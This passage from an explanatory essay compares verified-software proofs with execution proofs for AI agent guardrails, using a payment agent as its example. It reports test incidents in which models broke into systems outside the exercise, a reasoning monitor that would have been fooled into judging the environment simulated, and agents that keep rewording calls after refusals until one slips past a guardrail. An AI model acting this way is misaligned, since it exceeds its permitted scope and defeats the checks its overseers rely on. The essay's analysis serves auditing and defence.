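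Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a newer monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Proof that this monitor had run would have been accurate but would not have helped detect the incident.

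The policy for these tests would also have been hard to write. A guardrail could not simply forbid breaking into systems, because that was the models' task, and none of the prompts listed which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### A tick beside the payment

The owner may never look at these details. An accounting program would probably show a green tick or the word "verified" beside the payment, and the owner might take that to mean the right company had received the right amount. Jin and colleagues warn that their system can cause this kind of misplaced trust, but they did not test how people interpret its proofs. Other cases, such as the argument about lean-zip and the promotion of SP1, provide evidence that people read too much into proofs.

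The reader could also be a program. In Rhodes and Kang's design, a scheduler uses the certificate issued for each valid run to authorise the next action. If the certificate covered a payment to the wrong account, the agent might then mark the invoice as paid and delete the reminder.

### How far the comparison holds

An execution proof does not establish that the guardrail is correct, so the guardrail's mistakes should not count as failures of the proof. IronFleet's missing rule, by contrast, left a gap in the guarantee that its proof was meant to provide.

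Proofs had probably removed the bugs from the verified protocols that Fonseca and colleagues studied, but an execution proof doesn't remove any bugs from a guardrail. An agent's most common failures are therefore likely to be ordinary wrong verdicts and missing rules, with failures in the connecting code noticeably less common. The pattern from verified software should fit a guardrail like LeanGuard better, because its decision procedure has been proved correct.

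The cases are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen. They are well known because something failed despite a valid proof, whereas nobody has reported a functional defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. Most of the bugs were also accidents. Such a bug does harm only when a rare instruction or a duplicate packet triggers it, and some did none for years.

In other ways, the comparison makes guardrails look better than they are. Kobeissi could check libcrux against a published standard, and Gunton could do the same for SP1, but no standard specifies which payments an owner will regret. Hempel and colleagues write that a user's intent "can rarely be fully specified in advance". The owner could specify the amount and the payee, but probably wouldn't think to mention that the printer had agreed to a discount.

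A verdict from a language model is also less dependable than a rule, especially if the agent keeps trying. In the LeanGuard tests, one small model made 271 blocked calls in pursuit of 141 different actions. LeanGuard's rules are exact, so repeating a forbidden call in the same circumstances never helps. Suppose instead that a guardrail catches 95% of harmful calls and that its mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is then

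1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is more than one half after 14 attempts. Real mistakes are not independent, and a guardrail may give similar calls the same verdict every time, so this is only an illustration. But a high success rate on single calls gives less protection against an agent that rewords its request after each refusal.

The biggest difference is that the agent's developer may be hostile. The people who built Verdi and libcrux wanted their software to work, and networks duplicate packets by chance, but an agent's developer might profit from bad advice or an extra fee. Ryan's forged quantum proof and TEE.fail are closer to this situation than the accidental bugs are.

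The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for predicting them. An auditor of the payment agent would do best to start with the rules and the verdicts, then look for other ways money could leave the account. If the developer owns the server, the auditor should first check whether the developer could have forged the attestation, because a forged attestation would make the rest of the evidence worthless.
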